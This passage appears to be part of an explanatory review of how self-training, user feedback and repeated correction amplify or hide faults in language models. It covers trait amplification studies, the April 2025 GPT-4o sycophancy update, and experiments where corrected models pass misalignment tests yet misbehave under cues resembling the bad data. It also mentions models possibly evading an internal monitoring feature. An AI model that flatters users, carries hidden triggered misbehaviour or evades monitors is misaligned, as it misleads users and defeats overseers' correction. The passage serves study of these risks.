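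A developer could check this before training by having people grade a sample of answers at different scores. But the check would not have predicted most of the effects in these experiments. Africa and Mani found that fine-tuning on a model's own answers without selection explained much of the reduction in reward hacking and emergent misalignment. Selection and self-revision mattered more for the rise in sycophancy.

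### When do traits grow over generations?

Roe and colleagues followed traits over many cycles of training on a model's own outputs. They gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misalignment, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone they call bliss. Each model then generated the training data for the next. Another language model scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a run as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's.

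With ordinary fine-tuning on documents, amplification occurred in 12 of 270 runs (4.4%). In the rest, the trait faded or stayed roughly constant. Fine-tuning on chat answers gave similar results. The cases of amplification were fragile. One model became more superstitious over the cycles when its initial training used 24 examples, but with 26 examples the trait almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. When Roe and colleagues repeated that kind of run ten times from the same first model with new random seeds, superstition never rose again, while sycophancy did in five of ten repeats. When they also retrained the first model, amplification almost never recurred.

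Strong amplification also tended to ruin the model. The model with the most superstitious output ended up writing little except lucky emojis. A developer would quickly notice this kind of failure, which limits the danger.

#### Continual DPO

With DPO, by contrast, superstitious optimism and bliss grew in most settings, in some runs to an extreme. In each cycle, training continued from the latest weights, with the latest model's answers marked as preferred and the initial model's as rejected, as if users always liked the newest version better. The models often remained fairly coherent, although their sentences became much shorter.

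When Roe and colleagues restarted every cycle from the initial model, amplification mostly disappeared. It occurred only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and even then it stopped after the second cycle. In continual training, each cycle starts from the previous cycle's model and moves it further from the initial one. Restarting limits the total movement to what one cycle can produce.

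The reassuring results are a poor guide to sequential fine-tuning, in which the weights carry over as well as the data. The ordinary fine-tuning runs restarted from the initial model by default, so only the data carried a trait forward. The difference between 12 in 270 and reliable amplification may be due as much to restarting as to the choice between SFT and DPO. The experiments also used small datasets and only 12 test questions for each trait.

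Restarting discards what the model learned in earlier rounds, so a developer might prefer to limit the number of DPO cycles that build directly on one another, a compromise that Roe and colleagues suggest.

#### Selection by users

Users can create a reward without anyone designing one. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) consider a model whose users filter its answers by choosing which to share online, where developers collect them to train the next model. They prove that fine-tuning only on answers that pass such a filter changes the weights in the same direction as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for those answers and 0 for the rest. This is because basic reinforcement learning multiplies each answer's gradient by its reward, so rejected answers contribute nothing and the remaining gradients are those of supervised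 fine-tuning.

Training a model on its own outputs can work very well when a reliable filter selects them. Corrêa and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for five generations on its own solutions to planning puzzles, keeping only those that a checking program found correct. The number of solved tasks rose by 196% for both stacking blocks and the box-pushing game Sokoban, and by 401% for planning Mars rover work. Each generation continued from the previous weights, so continual training is not harmful in itself when the filter stays independent of the model.

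Users' choices about which answers to share are a less dependable filter. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are flattering and users share flattering answers twice as often as candid ones. If each new model exactly imitates the shared answers, the flattering share rises to 46%, 63% and 77% over the next three generations. Corrêa and colleagues warn that such a hidden reward, which nobody would have chosen, could conflict with safety training.

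### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case of this kind in a deployed model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. By OpenAI's account, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. The company believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

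Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together such changes can reverse which answer earns the higher reward. Suppose the combined reward is 1 point higher for a candid answer than for a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.4 points towards flattery. Any one change leaves candour ahead by 0.6 points, so testing the changes separately would not reveal a reversal. Any two leave candour ahead by 0.2 points, but all three put flattery ahead by 0.2, and training starts to reinforce it.

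#### What the tests missed

The update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison test liked it. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because the users' response was positive.

The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against the release, while managers favoured a version that users returned to more often.

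The user test was poorly suited to catching this fault because, like the new reward signal, it measured whether people liked the answers. A model that learned to flatter users would do well on both. An independent measure, such as whether the model still corrected users who were wrong, could have shown whether high ratings came from better answers or from flattery.

#### Why the rollback worked

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

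The rollback worked because OpenAI still had the old weights and could deploy them without knowing which change had caused the problem. The target had also stayed the same, since OpenAI's Model Spec, its written description of intended behaviour, already discouraged sycophancy. The new behaviour was therefore drift and not a change of policy, even though users had rewarded it. Rolling back also lost little, because no later update had yet built on the faulty one.

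Restoring an earlier version of a model also restores its faults. The Decoder reports that the restored March version had problems with sycophancy too. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article, dates one of the first signs of trouble to March, when the company's leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The rollback removed what the April update had added, but getting closer to the written standard required further training and new tests. OpenAI has since committed to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch.

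### Faults that tests can't see

Clymer and colleagues argued in November 2025 that repeated correction leaves behind the faults that are hardest to detect with tests. Developers fix the faults they find, and when they find none, they release the model and build the next update on top of it, with any undetected faults still in place.

If each update has a probability p of introducing a fault and the tests detect a fault with probability d, the chance of at least one undetected fault after n updates is

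1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ.

If each update has a 2% chance of introducing a fault and 90% of faults are detected, each update has a 0.2% chance of leaving an undetected fault. The chance of at least one undetected fault is 9.5% after 50 updates and 33% after 200. Raising detection to 99% lowers the chance after 50 updates to 1%.

The formula assumes that updates are independent, both in whether they introduce a fault and in whether the tests catch it. Real tests may miss the same kind of fault in every update. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the tests can detect every fault of a certain kind and a 10% chance that they can detect none. The chance of at least one undetected fault after 50 updates is then 6.4%, which is lower than the formula gives, but a model that has one is more likely to have several.

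The calculation also assumes that a fault missed once will never be caught later, and that correction always removes the faults it targets. Much of the disagreement over the argument is about these two assumptions.

#### Later tests might catch the fault

Continued testing can catch faults that earlier rounds missed, but this depends on developers adding new kinds of test, as OpenAI did after April 2025. Repeating the same test will miss any fault that its questions don't touch. If every later round instead had an independent 90% chance of finding each old fault, the chance that one remained undetected after the 50th update would be only about 0.2%.

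Public use provides such tests on a huge scale, and within days it exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy, which was visible in ordinary conversations. Users would be much slower to discover a fault that appears only in rare circumstances or that benefits them.

#### Correction can hide a fault

Experiments support the worry that correction may only appear to work. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which made the models misbehave on unrelated subjects. They then trained the models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. After this, the models could pass the standard tests for misalignment, but they misbehaved again when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the original code data.

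Mixing good data with bad from the start had the same effect. After training on 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations, the models gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test, but with the coding prompt, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt described a fishing trip instead.

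This weakens the assumption that correcting a detected fault removes it. If corrective training hid a fifth of the detected faults in the earlier example instead of removing them, the chance that each update leaves a hidden fault would rise from 0.2% to 0.56%, and the chance of at least one hidden fault after 50 updates would rise from 9.5% to 24%.

Dubiński and colleagues also found that the corrections reduced misbehaviour when the cue was present but did not eliminate it. They still consider the methods worthwhile for developers who know the methods' limits. A developer who remembers what the bad data looked like can put similar cues into the tests. In a long stream of unscreened data, however, nobody may know that there were bad examples or what they looked like.

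#### Measurements inside the model

Another reply is that a developer can look for faults in a model's internal activations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" feature that perfectly separated misaligned models from others in one set of tests. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat for rewards, even though that model scored 0% on the main behavioural test of misalignment. When the researchers mixed incorrect answers into the training data, the feature became more active at 5% incorrect answers, before the model visibly misbehaved.

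Such a measurement could give early warning during a sequence of updates, since behaviour can look normal while internal representations keep changing. But it detects only the kinds of fault for which researchers have found a feature. A feature chosen at the start may also become less informative as later training changes the representations. If developers train models to keep the feature inactive, the models may learn to misbehave without activating it.

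The same paper supports a more optimistic view of correction. Fine-tuning on secure code realigned a misaligned model in only 35 steps, and fine-tuning on correct health advice reduced misaligned answers on the test to 0.5% in the same number of steps. However, the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code, the original fault, more often than the one trained on secure code.

#### When models help with the correction

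Undetected faults become harder to rule out if AI systems are used to look for them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps researchers align the next. It argues that even without sabotage by the agents or an obvious failure to find a solution, their research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, because much alignment research involves judgements that are hard to check. The developers would then release the next generation with unjustified confidence.

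Separate reviewers would reduce this risk only if they made different mistakes. If one reviewer misses 10% of errors, adding a second with the same miss rate leaves 1% undetected if their misses are independent, but still 10% if both miss the same errors. Agents trained from the same base model on similar data may well be closer to the second case.
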